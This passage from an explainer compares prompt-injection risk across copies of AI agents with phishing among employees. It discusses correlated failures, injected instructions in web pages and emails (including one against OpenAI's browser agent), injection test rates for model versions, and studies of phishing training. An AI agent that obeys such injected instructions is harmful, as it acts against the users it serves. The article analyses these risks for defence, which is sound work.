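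Neither extreme is realistic. People who receive the same email don't respond independently, because a good story appeals to many of them. Each of the hospital's ten emails drew between 18 and 308 clicks per 1,000 employees. If employees had clicked independently at the average rate of 12.7%, the number of clicks per 1,000 would rarely have fallen far outside 105 to 150. People's failures are therefore correlated too, though no email in the study fooled even a third of its recipients.

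Copies of a model are not perfectly correlated either. They handle different tasks, and most systems choose their words partly at random, so the same input can fail on one run and succeed on the next, as OpenAI's restructuring email did. Suppose 4% of attacks can work, and each of these succeeds on any given copy half the time. The average is still 20 failures per 1,000 copies, but the standard deviation is about 98. That is well below the 140 for perfectly correlated copies, but more than 20 times the figure for independent targets.

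Copies also have to receive the attack to fail together. An injected instruction on a popular web page could reach thousands of agents in a day, while one in a private email might reach only one. The calculation for copies assumes that all 1,000 receive the same input before anyone notices. A company can make this less likely by deploying agents gradually or by stopping them all when a few behave oddly.

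### Repairing models and training people

A single repair reaches every identical copy of a model, which is a large advantage because nobody can update 20,000 employees that way. When OpenAI trained its browser agent to recognise the injected resignation letter, every user of the updated agent benefited without having to learn anything.

Ho and colleagues studied phishing training at UC San Diego Health. Some employees who clicked on a fake phishing email saw a lesson on how to spot one, while a control group saw only an error page. Over the whole study, the groups that received lessons fell for the fake emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The researchers also found no sign that employees did better soon after their compulsory annual security course.

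One reason is that people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not help and may even have made people more vulnerable.

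Repairing a model does differ from training people, but a new model isn't always safer than the old one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5 in the prompt-injection test quoted by Schneier on Security (20.0% against 20.8%). In the red-team study, the single persuasive message worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. An update that weakens a defence reaches every copy as quickly as one that strengthens it, whereas an employer's whole staff is unlikely to become that much easier to fool overnight. Repairs may also never reach downloaded copies of open models, because people can keep using the old version.

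Organisations can also use one person's experience to protect everyone else. Lain and colleagues found that when employees could report suspicious emails, their reports revealed new phishing campaigns quickly, the extra work was manageable, and staff kept reporting over long periods. The employees who clicked had not become better at spotting phishing, but a few sceptical colleagues are enough to raise the alarm. This works because employees don't all react to an email in the same way.
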